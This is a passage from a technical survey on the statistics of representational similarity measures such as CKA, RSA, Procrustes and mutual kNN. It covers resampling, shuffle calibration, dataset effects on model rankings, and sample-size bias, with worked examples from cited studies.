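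With 1,000 images, the spread of scores across subsets of 500 needs no adjustment. The spread across subsets of 900 must be multiplied by 3, and reporting it unadjusted would make the score look three times as precise as it is.

Splitting the M images into two halves gives two samples with no images in common. The difference between their scores shows how much the result could change if a study with M/2 images were repeated with new ones. This difference is typically about twice the standard error for all M images. A single split gives only a very rough estimate, so it is better to average the size of the difference over many random splits.

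| Method | Images in each score | What the spread estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | M, with repeats | Standard error for M images |
| Subsets | m, all different | Standard error for M images, after multiplying by √(m/(M − m)) |
| Disjoint halves | M/2, all different | Twice the standard error for M images, from the difference between halves |

Close agreement between halves of the image sample isn't evidence against bias, because both halves have the same bias, which is larger than the full sample's. Averaging their CKA scores doesn't reduce it. Chun and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which several laboratories study the same brain area with different animals and photographs. The remedy, as in minibatch CKA, is to average the HSIC estimates before dividing. With Chun and colleagues' estimator, the bias then shrinks as more laboratories contribute.

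### Resampling images and subjects together

Brain studies sample people or animals as well as images. A common way to compare two models is to compute each model's RSA score for every subject and run a t-test on the differences. The result applies to new subjects, but only for the same images. To generalise to both, a researcher can redraw subjects and images together in each bootstrap sample. (For artificial networks, separate training runs can take the place of subjects.)

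Schütt and colleagues found that this simple two-way bootstrap gives too large a variance. Let S be the variance that comes from the choice of subjects, I the variance from the choice of images, and E the variance from measurement noise and from differences in how individual subjects respond to individual images. Schütt and colleagues show that, approximately,

true variance = S + I + E

bootstrap of subjects only = S + E

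bootstrap of images only = I + E

bootstrap of both = S + I + 3E

Redrawing subjects also redraws their noise, so E enters the first bootstrap without anyone adding it. It enters again through the images, and a third time through the combination of the two. The surplus cancels in

corrected variance = 2 · (subjects only + images only) − both

For example, if S = 1, I = 4 and E = 2, the true variance is 7. The two one-way bootstraps give 3 and 6, the two-way bootstrap gives 11, and the correction gives 2 · (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. Because subtracting noisy estimates can give a very inaccurate result, the method keeps the corrected value no lower than the larger one-way estimate and no higher than the two-way estimate.

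Two distances that involve the same image are dependent because they share the noise in the response to it. Redrawing whole images accounts for this dependence when estimating the spread of a score. But the dependence also affects the score itself, because an ordinary correlation counts some of the evidence twice. Schütt and colleagues therefore tested "whitened" versions of the Pearson correlation and the cosine similarity, which adjust for the expected correlations between distances. These distinguished models better on average, though some areas of mouse visual cortex were easier to identify with the ordinary versions.

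Models with adjustable weights can fit quirks of the images, so Schütt and colleagues fit them on some of the subjects and images, test them on others, and repeat this procedure within every bootstrap sample.

### False positives and the number of images

Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers ignore the choice of images. They compared two models that were equally good across 1,000 images, but each simulated experiment used only some of those images. Tests that treated only the subjects as a random sample should have found a significant difference 5% of the time, but with 40 subjects they found one up to 60% of the time. The rate rose with the number of subjects because adding subjects gives a more precise measurement of which model happens to do better on the chosen images. For tests that also resampled the images, the rate stayed below 5%.

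In some simulations the tests' false-positive rate was below 1%, and a reviewer asked whether such cautious tests would miss real differences. Schütt and colleagues replied that those simulations had made the two models exactly equal on the images used, so there was no variation between images for the tests to account for. When the images did vary, only the less cautious tests failed. The researchers accept that a method with a false-positive rate closer to 5% might detect more differences.

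A more realistic simulation generated artificial brain scans from the layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and tested whether the layer behind each scan could be identified. With 40 or more images, the bootstrap gave the right standard error. With fewer, it overestimated the standard error, which reduces statistical power but doesn't create false positives. When the simulation varied subjects as well as images, a wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in only 0.3% of cases. Results for recordings from mouse visual cortex were also accurate once there were about 40 images.

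The ability to tell models apart grew as a power law in the number of images, of subjects and of repeated measurements. Adding images helped most in the AlexNet simulation, because scores there varied more between images than between subjects. In tests based on brain scans of five people, Schütt and colleagues could distinguish visual areas with at least 30 images and 16 scanning runs.

Forty images are therefore enough to estimate how uncertain an RSA score is, though the uncertainty may be large. These simulations compared RDMs and left out repeated images, so they don't show that an off-the-shelf bootstrap of CKA would work as well.

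### Comparing a score with chance

An interval that excludes zero is weak evidence that two layers share anything interesting. Schütt and colleagues point out that even very different representations tend to have positive RDM correlations, because they inherit similarity from the images. For plug-in CKA, the chance level is also above zero.

Null calibration compares a similarity score with a chance level estimated from the data instead of with zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffle the rows of one layer's table and leave the other unchanged, so that one network's response to a dog may be paired with the other network's response to a car. This removes only the pairing; each table keeps its width and internal structure. They shuffle and recompute the score K times, usually with K between 200 and 500.

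They then sort the shuffled scores together with the real score s and find the threshold τ below which about 95% of them lie. The calibrated score is

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A perfect score stays at 1. The p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the real one, with the real one included in the count:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores ≥ s) / (K + 1)

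On 1,000 images, a raw CKA of 0.75 gives a calibrated score of 0.24 for layers of 2,048 independent units, where τ is about 0.67. For layers with 100 effective dimensions, τ is about 0.09 and the same raw CKA gives a calibrated score of 0.73.

In a simple case, this rescaling nearly recovers the population CKA. If two layers of N independent units have a population CKA of c, their plug-in score is about (N + cM)/(N + M), and their average shuffled score is N/(N + M). If the threshold were this average, the formula would return exactly c. The actual threshold is slightly higher, so the calibrated score is slightly below c. In simulations, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Unlike debiasing, calibration also works for measures with no known correction.

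The test also takes little compute for CKA, since each shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of an existing Gram matrix. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles take 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. Shape distance takes longer because each shuffle requires a new rotation. Other researchers use the test without the rescaling. For instance, *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) applies 1,000 shuffles to the CKA between two networks that have learned to exchange messages.

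Researchers who compare whole networks often report the highest score among all pairs of layers. This maximum rises with depth even if every layer is random, because a deeper network has more pairs that could score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues calibrate the maximum itself, since calibrating each pair separately doesn't solve the problem. For each shuffle, they reorder every layer of one network in the same way and find the maximum again. They then compare the real maximum with the shuffled ones.

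### Which trends with model size remained

Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text. The evidence included similarity scores that rose with model size. But larger models are wider and deeper, and either difference can raise a score by chance alone.

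The study compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, using the best pair of layers for each model pair. It then correlated the scores with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. Mutual kNN is the share of each image's k nearest neighbours that two layers have in common, here with k = 10.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
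|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence in CKA and Procrustes similarity came largely from width and depth. A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one, but no trend remained for debiased CKA. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, so its raw trend may come from the search over more pairs of layers in deeper models.

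Mutual kNN hardly changed because its chance level is k/(M − 1), about 0.01 here, however wide the layers are. Its trend also held in comparisons between language models and video models. A version of CKA sensitive to the exact distances between close neighbours showed no alignment after calibration. The models therefore seem to be growing more similar in which images are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

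All 204 model pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual kNN, and most had the lowest p-value possible with 500 shuffles. A significance test alone would not have shown the difference between the two measures.

### How an interval differs from a chance level

*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends that RSA studies use shuffling to find the chance level and the bootstrap to see how much a result depends on the images tested. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same score.

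The two layers in the earlier example share only a very strong response to a rare kind of image. If one of 1,000 test images is of that kind, plug-in CKA is 0.99. Shuffling almost always separates the two strong responses, which drops the score to about 0.003, so the calibrated score is still 0.99 and p is as low as it can be. The bootstrap shows that this agreement, though real, depends on a single image. About 37% of bootstrap samples leave that image out and score around 0.17. The rest score near 0.99, so a 95% interval covers almost everything between.

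Conversely, two wide layers may have a plug-in CKA that hardly varies between samples but is no higher than the shuffled scores.

### Where resampling fails

The bootstrap is unreliable when two layers are unrelated. For layers of one unit each, HSIC is the square of the covariance between the units. The true covariance is 0, but the sample covariance will be some small number c. Bootstrap covariances scatter around c instead of 0, which makes their squares vary more. If the responses have variance 1, the true variance of the HSIC estimate is about 2/M². The bootstrap gives about 2/M² + 4c²/M, which is three times as large on average and varies from sample to sample. Shuffling avoids this because it simulates unrelated layers directly.

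CKD has the same difficulty when two systems are nearly identical. One would then have to test by shuffling something other than the images, such as which units belong to which system.

Xiong and colleagues object to correcting scores with an empirical zero point because it can't make up for a biased selection of images or neurons. They prefer an unbiased estimator. That is a good option for CKD, but they prove that none exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. Its unbiasedness also depends on the images being random draws from the intended source, so it can't make up for a biased selection either.

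A bootstrap resamples only the images already in the sample. If a rare kind of photograph, say one in 10,000, dominates the population value and the sample contains none, every bootstrap score will leave out its effect. An interval computed from everyday photographs also doesn't apply to tissue scans or drawings.

Even within one source, images often come in groups, such as frames of the same video or photographs of the same object. Treating them as independent makes the sample seem larger than it is, so a bootstrap should resample whole groups. Gröger and colleagues say that shuffles must preserve the grouping too. The choice of shuffle also determines what the test measures. In a set of half dogs and half cars, shuffling all the images tests whether two layers agree on anything, including the difference between dogs and cars, while shuffling only within each category tests whether they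 agree on anything beyond that difference.

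## Whether a change of images alters conclusions or only scores

Most studies compare similarity scores rather than rely on their exact values. They test, for example, whether network A is more like B than like C, or whether some training method makes networks more alike. These comparisons come out the same if new images lower every score by 0.2, but they can reverse if the images lower some scores and raise others. Khaous and Wisniewski call the shift that all systems share the common effect of a choice. They call the variation in that shift between systems its differential effect, and only this effect can change a ranking.

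### Vision models on many datasets

Ciernik and colleagues ran the largest test with images. They first released it in 2024, and the figures here come from the extended 2025 conference version. Of their 64 vision models, 30 had learned to name labelled classes (supervised training), 20 had learned from images without labels (self-supervised), and 14 had learned to match images with text. The 23 datasets included general collections such as ImageNet, single-subject collections such as flowers or aircraft, medical scans, satellite pictures and textures.

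The researchers took one late layer from each model and scaled every response to the same length, which limits the influence of dominant images. They then computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each dataset. The Pearson correlation between the scores on two datasets averaged 0.756 across all 253 pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

The scores themselves often changed from one dataset to the next. They changed most for pairs of models with moderate similarity, and little for pairs that were very similar or very dissimilar on average. This pattern became stronger when the researchers stretched the upper end of the scale to counter the ceiling at 1, which could produce part of the pattern by squeezing high scores together.

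Even with a correlation of 0.756, many model pairs can change order between datasets. If the scores on two datasets follow a joint normal distribution, two randomly chosen model pairs swap places with probability arccos(0.756)/π, or about 23%, compared with 50% by chance. These reversals would mostly involve model pairs with similar scores, so a large difference on one dataset is likely to persist on another, but a small one may not. This explains how Ciernik and colleagues can describe the order of the pairs as largely consistent and also conclude that similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets.

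Training objective affected how consistent relative similarities were across datasets more than architecture or model size did. Relative similarities were most consistent for self-supervised models, even when these were compared with models trained in other ways, and least consistent between image-text and supervised models. Image-text models had the highest similarity scores with one another, but their relative scores carried over to new datasets less well than those of self-supervised models.

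Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training with labels or captions fits a model's features to particular categories, so the features generalise poorly to images outside them. They also suggest that the layer they used in self-supervised models may be further from the model's training task than the layers used in the others. To rule out architecture and size as causes, they repeated the analysis with six reference models, one convolutional network and one transformer for each training objective, and the self-supervised advantage remained. Training data are harder to rule out, because no image-text model in the collection had trained on ImageNet and only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets.

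The same models mostly came out as alike across general photograph collections, but the results from aircraft photographs, retinal scans and tissue scans matched those from hardly any other dataset. A similarity ranking based on everyday photographs is therefore reasonable evidence for other everyday photographs, but weak evidence for medical images.

Most of these results held under other similarity measures. RSA gave the same pattern across training objectives, although its consistency values correlated only moderately with those from linear CKA. With a version of CKA that emphasises close neighbours, training objective was still the main influence, but supervised pairs were more consistent than image-text pairs, the reverse of the linear CKA result.

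One broader conclusion did change with the dataset, namely whether models with similar representations also have similar accuracy. The link was strong on single-subject datasets, where accurate models nearly always had similar representations, but weak on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models did not. A researcher testing the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that better models converge, could therefore find support on a flower dataset and little on ImageNet. The images alone may not be responsible, because the classification task also changes with the dataset.

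*Wild Comparisons* (Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024), a smaller workshop study, supports the view that model rankings mostly survive a change of images. It compared models on images unlike their training data and on narrow subsets, such as a single class. The scores changed, but the relative order of the models changed little "for reasonable datasets". According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, scores shifted significantly for both CKA and Procrustes, and similarity on images like the training data correlated significantly with similarity on images unlike it.

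Rankings may hold when the images change partly because images on which one group of networks disagrees tend to make other groups disagree too, a pattern Saha and colleagues found. In their tests, networks' responses also agreed more closely on images to which many models gave the same label, right or wrong. If CKA behaves similarly, replacing easy photographs with difficult ones would mainly lower most scores together rather than change their order.

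### Vowels in place of images

Khaous and Wisniewski report much larger effects, but in speech. Their test items are vowel categories, such as the vowels in "beat" and "bit", chosen because phoneticians can measure how the categories should be arranged without using a model. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a two-dimensional map, and the distances on that map form a reference RDM. An RSA score against this reference measures how well a model reproduces the layout, so the researchers can tell when a choice of vowels leads to a wrong answer and not just a different one.

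Twenty-seven representations were scored in fifteen languages. Pretrained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, simple spectral features 0.85, and untrained networks 0.50. A model trained only on images, given the sound as pictures of its spectrum, scored 0.33.

To test the choice of vowels, they used English, the only language in the sample with 28 categories. They drew 500 random sets of categories at each of several sizes and measured how far one pretrained speech model led one set of spectral features. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that the leads follow a normal distribution.

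| Categories | Average lead | Spread between draws | Draws with the spectral features ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 1% |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – | – |

Two analysts who each picked five categories would report leads that differed by 0.146 on average, and about a third of such analysts would conclude that the spectral features were better.

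Random sets might include choices that no phonetician would make. When Khaous and Wisniewski kept only sets whose vowels were spaced about as widely as those of real languages, the spread at five categories fell by 22% but was still twice the lead. They also tried to predict the lead from four statistics describing how well a set covers the vowel map. These explained only a tenth of the variation, so they recommend that researchers list the categories they used instead of summarising them.

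### Why set size can matter and not matter

Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the number of categories has no measurable effect, because going from 5 to 28 changed the average lead over 500 draws by only 0.005. Small sets therefore introduced no noticeable bias in the comparison. But the spread between draws fell more than sixfold between 5 and 20 categories, consistent with the rule that variance falls as researchers add test items. The number of categories therefore matters a great deal to a researcher who runs one study, because that study has only one draw.

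Some of the fall in spread comes from overlap, because any two sets of 20 categories out of 28 share at least 12. Sets of photographs drawn from a practically unlimited source would overlap far less, so these figures can't be used to predict how fast the spread would shrink for photographs.

The average difference between two scores can stay constant as the number of images changes, even when the average scores don't. If a small set inflated both scores by the same amount, subtracting one from the other would cancel the inflation. With plug-in CKA, the inflation may differ between the two scores, because the bias depends on the effective dimensions of each layer.

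### Which rankings survived

One representation's lead over another can change without disturbing the whole ranking. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore ranked all the representations on two different draws of English vowels and correlated the two rankings. They also correlated the rankings produced by RSA and Procrustes. The right-hand column leaves out the untrained networks and the image model.

| What changed | All 27 representations | 16 without the controls |
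|---|---|---|
| Another draw of 20 categories | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Another draw of 14 categories | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RSA replaced by Procrustes | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Another draw of 5 categories | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The choice of vowels changed the ranking less than the choice of measure did when there were 14 or more categories, but much more when there were five. With five, the rankings of the 16 representations correlated below 0.06 for a quarter of the pairs of draws. The paper's title says that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. This is true of the size of the lead, but it is true of rankings only when there are few categories. The comparison also depends on the language sample, since the RSA and Procrustes rankings correlated at 0.97 over all fifteen languages but at 0.87 in English alone.

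Small sets make rankings fragile because each item affects a large share of the distances. Five categories give ten distances, and each category is in four of them, so replacing one changes 40% of the data. With 14 categories, replacing one changes 13 of 91 distances, or 14%. With 1,000 images, replacing one would change 0.2% of the distances.

RSA also becomes coarse when there are few items. For m distances without ties, Spearman correlation is

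1 − 6 · Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a distance's two ranks. The sum of the squared differences is always an even number, so the score can only move in steps of 12/(m(m² − 1)). With ten distances, one step is 0.012, and the average lead of 0.0545 is less than five steps. Khaous and Wisniewski found four models with exactly the same score at five categories. With 28 categories there are 378 distances, and the steps are too small to matter.

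The correlations also depend on which models are compared. Trained speech models will rank above untrained networks on any reasonable set of vowels, and these easy comparisons raise the correlation between rankings. Removing them lowered it from 0.93 to 0.84 at 14 categories. The average of 0.756 for vision models may be high for the same reason, since it comes from a deliberately varied collection. A researcher choosing between closely related networks should expect less agreement.

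Other choices about the vowels had uneven effects. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised scores by 0.077 on average, but by 0.12 for the six weakest representations and only 0.03 for the six strongest, so the strongest still led, but by less. Discarding recordings shorter than 100 milliseconds largely preserved the ranking of the eight models tested, with a correlation of 0.92. The ranking of languages by how far a speech model outscored the spectral features changed more, with a correlation of 0.51. In Polish, the spectral features had led by 0.047, and discarding the short recordings nearly eliminated that lead.

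These magnitudes may not apply to single photographs, because each vowel category averages many recordings. Khaous and Wisniewski predicted that the spread between draws would become negligible without this averaging, and they list the main part of that prediction as confirmed. They did not test the effect of item choice in vision. Their result is most relevant to studies that average photographs into a few classes or experimental conditions.

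### Rankings with fewer images and units

Xiong and colleagues instead tested rankings by drawing smaller samples from one source. They compared ten systems: four trained networks and recordings from three visual areas in each of two monkeys. They repeatedly estimated the centred kernel distance (CKD) between each pair of systems from small random samples of images and units, ranked the 45 distances from smallest to largest, and compared each ranking with the true one.

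They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings of the 45 distances agree. Tau is the share of the 990 pairs of distances that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a tau of 0.8 means that 10% of the pairs are reversed.

Tau was high when the numbers of images and units were roughly equal. These balanced samples did about as well as or better than samples with ten times as many images but few units, or the reverse. This matches the variance bound for CKD, in which having too few images or too few units soon limits precision. Plots of the estimated distances between the ten systems were clearer with 100 images and 100 units per system than with more images and fewer units.

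The test shows that a ranking can be wrong because the image sample is small, and that adding images may not fix it if too few units were recorded. It doesn't show whether the true ranking would hold for another kind of image, because all the samples came from one source.

### A finding that depended on the images

Some conclusions are about a trend rather than a ranking. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they become more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. Their evidence came from ImageNet and relied heavily on linear CKA. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) with networks trained on three datasets (ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10). They used linear CKA, Procrustes, a measure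 of shared nearest neighbours, and a measure that compares the topology of two networks' responses.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, similarity rose with robustness under all four measures. On the other two datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure showed a significant trend. The dataset therefore affected the conclusion more than the choice of measure did. But each group of networks was tested on the dataset it had trained on, so the difference could come from the training images, the test images or both.

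In a second comparison, the researchers kept the networks fixed and changed only the test images. To make each "inverted" image, they took a photograph from a different class than the target photograph and adjusted it until one network responded to it almost as it did to the target. The inverted image contains the features that this network uses but may lack others that usually accompany them, such as the dark background behind a fish. They then showed the inverted images to both networks in a pair. The second network responds as the first does only if it relies on similar features.

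With inverted images, similarity rose significantly with robustness on all three datasets. The change of images had an even larger effect on the networks' predictions, reversing the conclusion about whether more robust networks agree more often. They agreed less often about the class of ordinary photographs, but more often about the class of inverted images for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

The two kinds of image are partly used to test different things, since inverted images were designed to test whether networks use the same features. Inverted images also change with the robustness of the network they are made from. Those made from ordinary networks look almost the same as the starting photograph, whereas those made from robust networks visibly contain parts of the target. The rising trend on inverted images therefore reflects a change in the test images as well as in the networks. This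 study does not prove that switching between two samples of ordinary photographs could reverse a conclusion.

A set of images can also fail to rank models reliably, because noise can determine which model comes first when their predictions are nearly the same. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested this by simulation. The researchers used one model's distances between faces as artificial human judgements, added noise, and checked whether that model still matched the judgements best. For all three families of faces tested, faces chosen to make the models disagree identified the correct model more often than random faces did.

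### An experiment that would settle the question

No study has yet separated all the possible causes of variation in scores for images. That would require one fixed set of networks, many image sources, several separate draws from each source, and several measures applied to every draw. Ciernik and colleagues have most of what is needed, including public code and data, but they did not estimate how much of the variation comes from each cause.

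Generalizability theory, a statistical method for finding out why test scores vary, provides a way to tell whether a change of images alters conclusions or only scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the method for scores that language models assign to written responses. It estimates how much variance comes from the things being measured and how much comes from each condition of measurement. It also distinguishes relative error, which can change the order of the scores, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that all scores share.

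Applied to similarity scores, the things being measured are pairs of networks. Let V be the variance between pairs that persists under all conditions. Let S be the extra variance that arises because different sources favour different pairs, D the same for different draws from one source, and R the same for different measures. If a researcher averages over s sources, d draws from each and r measures, then, leaving out more complicated interactions,

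reliability of the ranking = V / ( V + S/s + D/(s·d) + R/r )

A value of 1 means that the order of the pairs would be the same under any equally acceptable conditions. Shifts that affect every pair equally don't appear in the formula. CKA and the Procrustes cosine use different scales, so the researcher would first need to standardise the scores within each measure.

For illustration, suppose V = 1, S = 0.3, D = 0.05 and R = 0.15.

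| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One source, one draw, one measure | 0.67 |
| The same, with ten times as many images | 0.69 |
| Four sources, one draw from each, one measure | 0.81 |
| Four sources, one draw from each, three measures | 0.88 |

Using ten times as many images hardly helps, because it reduces D to about 0.005 but leaves S and R unchanged. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a real case of this with probes that read information from models' internal activations. The wording around each test item changed the order of the models far more than the choice of items did. Unlimited items would have raised the reliability of the ranking only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.541.

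The vision results allow a rough estimate of S. If the 23 datasets are interchangeable and their scores have similar spreads, the average correlation of 0.756 is the reliability of a ranking from one dataset and one fixed measure. S and D together are then about a third of V. Averaging each pair's CKA over four datasets would raise the reliability to about 0.93. That figure is optimistic for unusual sources such as aircraft photographs and tissue scans, which are clearly not interchangeable with everyday photographs.

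Researchers also have to decide which conditions their claim should cover. Someone who cares only about linear CKA can treat the measure as fixed, and then R no longer counts as error. Someone who wants to make a claim about tissue scans should fix the source and sample only within it. The 2,016 pairs of vision models are not independent, because each model appears in 63 of them. Any uncertainty estimate should therefore resample whole models rather than pairs.

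The relative sizes of S, D and R would show which remedies matter most. If D is the largest source of error, researchers mainly need more images and accurate uncertainty intervals. If S is the largest, they need to choose and report their image sources more carefully, and a better estimator will not help much. A large R would mean the choice of measure can change the conclusion even when the images stay the same. Researchers should repeat the analysis within groups of closely related networks, because a varied collection makes V large and can make any ranking look reliable.

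## Which measures give the most repeatable scores

One consideration in choosing a measure is repeatability, meaning whether new images drawn from the same source give nearly the same score. The standard deviation across redraws isn't enough alone to compare measures, because a change of 0.05 can be large on one scale and trivial on another.

### A fair yardstick

For two layers with one unit each, linear CKA is the square of the Procrustes cosine, so the two scores carry the same information. Yet CKA can look much more repeatable. When the units' responses have a correlation of about 0.15, the cosine has a standard deviation of about 0.031 across samples of 1,000 images, more than three times CKA's standard deviation of about 0.009.

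Dividing each measure's spread by the score difference a researcher wants to detect gives its relative spread, which removes the discrepancy between the cosine and CKA. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.2 requires detecting a difference of 0.10 in the cosine or 0.03 in CKA, and the relative spread is 31% for both.

Two scores computed on the same images often rise and fall together, so the relevant spread for comparing them is the spread of their difference. In Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel experiments, the relative spread of the speech model's lead fell from 2.6 with five categories to 0.4 with twenty.

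Some ratios of this sort depend on the scale of the responses. Xiong and colleagues report the variance of their CKD² estimate divided by CKD², which suits their test of the variance bound. However, doubling all responses in both systems would multiply that ratio by 16, so it can't be used to compare CKD with other measures.

Judging measures by spread alone also favors those that repeat the same error. Two unrelated layers should score 0. With 2,048 independent units per layer and samples of 1,000 images, plug-in CKA instead averages about 0.67, with a standard deviation below 0.001. Debiased CKA averages about 0, with a larger standard deviation of about 0.0014.

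The plug-in estimator of shape distance can also give consistent scores that are biased. The moment estimator of Pospisil and colleagues reduces that bias, but its estimates vary more.

Bias can also shrink the difference researchers are looking for. Suppose two pairs of 2,048-unit layers have population CKAs of 0.2 and 0.4. On 1,000 images, their plug-in scores are about 0.74 and 0.80, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07. With 10,000 images, the gap is 0.17. A fair comparison of measures therefore needs to report bias as well as relative spread.

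### How well measures separate families of models

Two recent studies compare measures using a scale-free ratio called d′. This is the difference between the average score for models of the same family and the average for models of different families, divided by the typical standard deviation within those two groups.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports a d′ of 2.96 for Procrustes and 2.09 for linear predictivity, which scores how well a linear regression predicts one layer's responses from the other's. Two measures derived from canonical correlation analysis did worse. SVCCA, which first discards the directions with little variance, had a d′ of 1.02, and PWCCA, which gives more weight to the directions that explain more of a layer's responses, had a d′ of 1.55.

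*Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that RSA separated model families best, followed by SoftMatch (which approximately pairs individual units), Procrustes and linear predictivity. It also reports silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when each model is much closer to its own family than to any other. RSA scored 0.56, SoftMatch 0.29, Procrustes 0.21 and linear predictivity 0.13.

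In both studies, measures that align one layer with another separated families less well when they had more freedom to transform the layers. Williams and colleagues had found that this freedom also increases the number of images needed before a score levels off.

Neither study measures repeatability, though, because the spread in d′ comes from differences between models, not from redrawn images. A high d′ means a measure can tolerate more sampling error before the families overlap, but it doesn't show how much sampling error there is.

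### How many images CKA needs on ImageNet

Before comparing models across datasets, Ciernik and colleagues tested how CKA depends on the number of images. They took 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, computed CKA between their models at each sample size, and recorded how much the scores changed from one sample size to the next.

The test covered linear CKA and several versions with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. An RBF kernel replaces the inner product between the responses a and b to two images with

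k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / 2σ² )

The kernel value is 1 when the responses to two images are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. If σ is a fifth of the typical distance between two images, the kernel value is 0.61 for a pair separated by σ and about 0.000004 for a pair at the typical distance. CKA with such a narrow kernel is a local measure because it depends almost entirely on which images are close neighbours, whereas linear CKA is a global measure that uses all pairs.

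Most versions of CKA gave stable scores with 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total. The version with the narrowest kernel, σ = 0.2, needed 30 per class, or 30,000.

One likely reason is that close pairs are rare. If an image's close neighbours mostly belong to its own class, a sample with one image per class contains almost no informative pairs. Ten images per class give 45,000 same-class pairs, less than 0.1% of all pairs, and 30 per class give 435,000.

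A narrow kernel can also increase the bias of plug-in CKA. As the kernel narrows, each image's kernel value with itself stays at 1, while most values between different images shrink to nearly 0. Suppose each image has a kernel value near 1 with one in every thousand other images and near 0 with the rest. Two unrelated layers would then have a plug-in CKA of about 0.50 with 1,000 images, 0.09 with 10,000 and 0.03 with 30,000. Ciernik and colleagues don't mention debiasing, so this bias may partly explain why the narrow kernel needed more images.

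One experiment measured this spread directly by computing CKA for all 15 pairs of six models on 500 random subsets of ImageNet. Linear CKA was stable across subsets of 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow kernel varied slightly more, even though its subsets held 30,000 images. If the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, the narrow kernel's spread would have been about 1.7 times as large with subsets of 10,000, so the difference at equal sample sizes is probably greater than the experiment shows.

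These are raw spreads, and the two kernels produce scores with different ranges, so a fair comparison would also have to consider how far apart the models' average scores were under each kernel.

How close a levelled-off score is to its population value depends on how fast its bias shrinks as the number of images, M, grows. If the bias falls as 1/M, as in plug-in CKA, the change in score between M and 2M images equals the bias that remains at 2M. For example, a change of 0.005 means that a bias of 0.005 remains. For unrelated layers, the plug-in Procrustes cosine falls only as 1/√M, so the bias remaining at 2M is about 2.4 times the change between M and 2M. A Procrustes curve that looks flat can therefore be further from its population value than an equally flat CKA curve.

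### Why mutual kNN drifts when k is fixed

Mutual kNN is a more strictly local measure. It finds each image's k nearest neighbours in two layers and averages the fraction that the layers have in common. Researchers usually set k to 10.

With a fixed k, the score has no single population value, because adding images means comparing the two layers on finer neighbourhoods. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 images, but only the nearest 0.001% of a million.

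Suppose two layers agree completely about which of 100 equally common categories an image belongs to, but arrange the images within each category independently. Their mutual kNN scores would be:

| Images (M) | k = 10 | k = M/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same layers, but the k = 10 scores differ because holding k fixed as M changes also changes the fraction of images in each neighbourhood. Each score is correct for its own neighbourhood size, so correcting the estimator would not make the column constant. Increasing k in proportion to M keeps the quantity being estimated the same.

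Averaging over small batches works for HSIC but not for mutual kNN, because a fixed number of neighbours is a larger share of a small batch than of a large one. Ten neighbours are 10% of a batch of 100 but 1% of a batch of 1,000. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) compared batch averages with the score on the full dataset for two stages of a vision model's training. The error for mutual kNN stopped shrinking even as they added more batches.

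### Image and text models on up to 15 million items

The size of the set matters for the Platonic representation hypothesis, because much of the evidence that image and language models converge comes from mutual kNN on 1,024 captioned images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with an image model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLlama. It looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions each time, but enlarged the search set, first to a million Wikipedia items and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection gathered from the web.

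With k = 10, agreement between the image and text models fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, but with k = M/100 it stayed stable.

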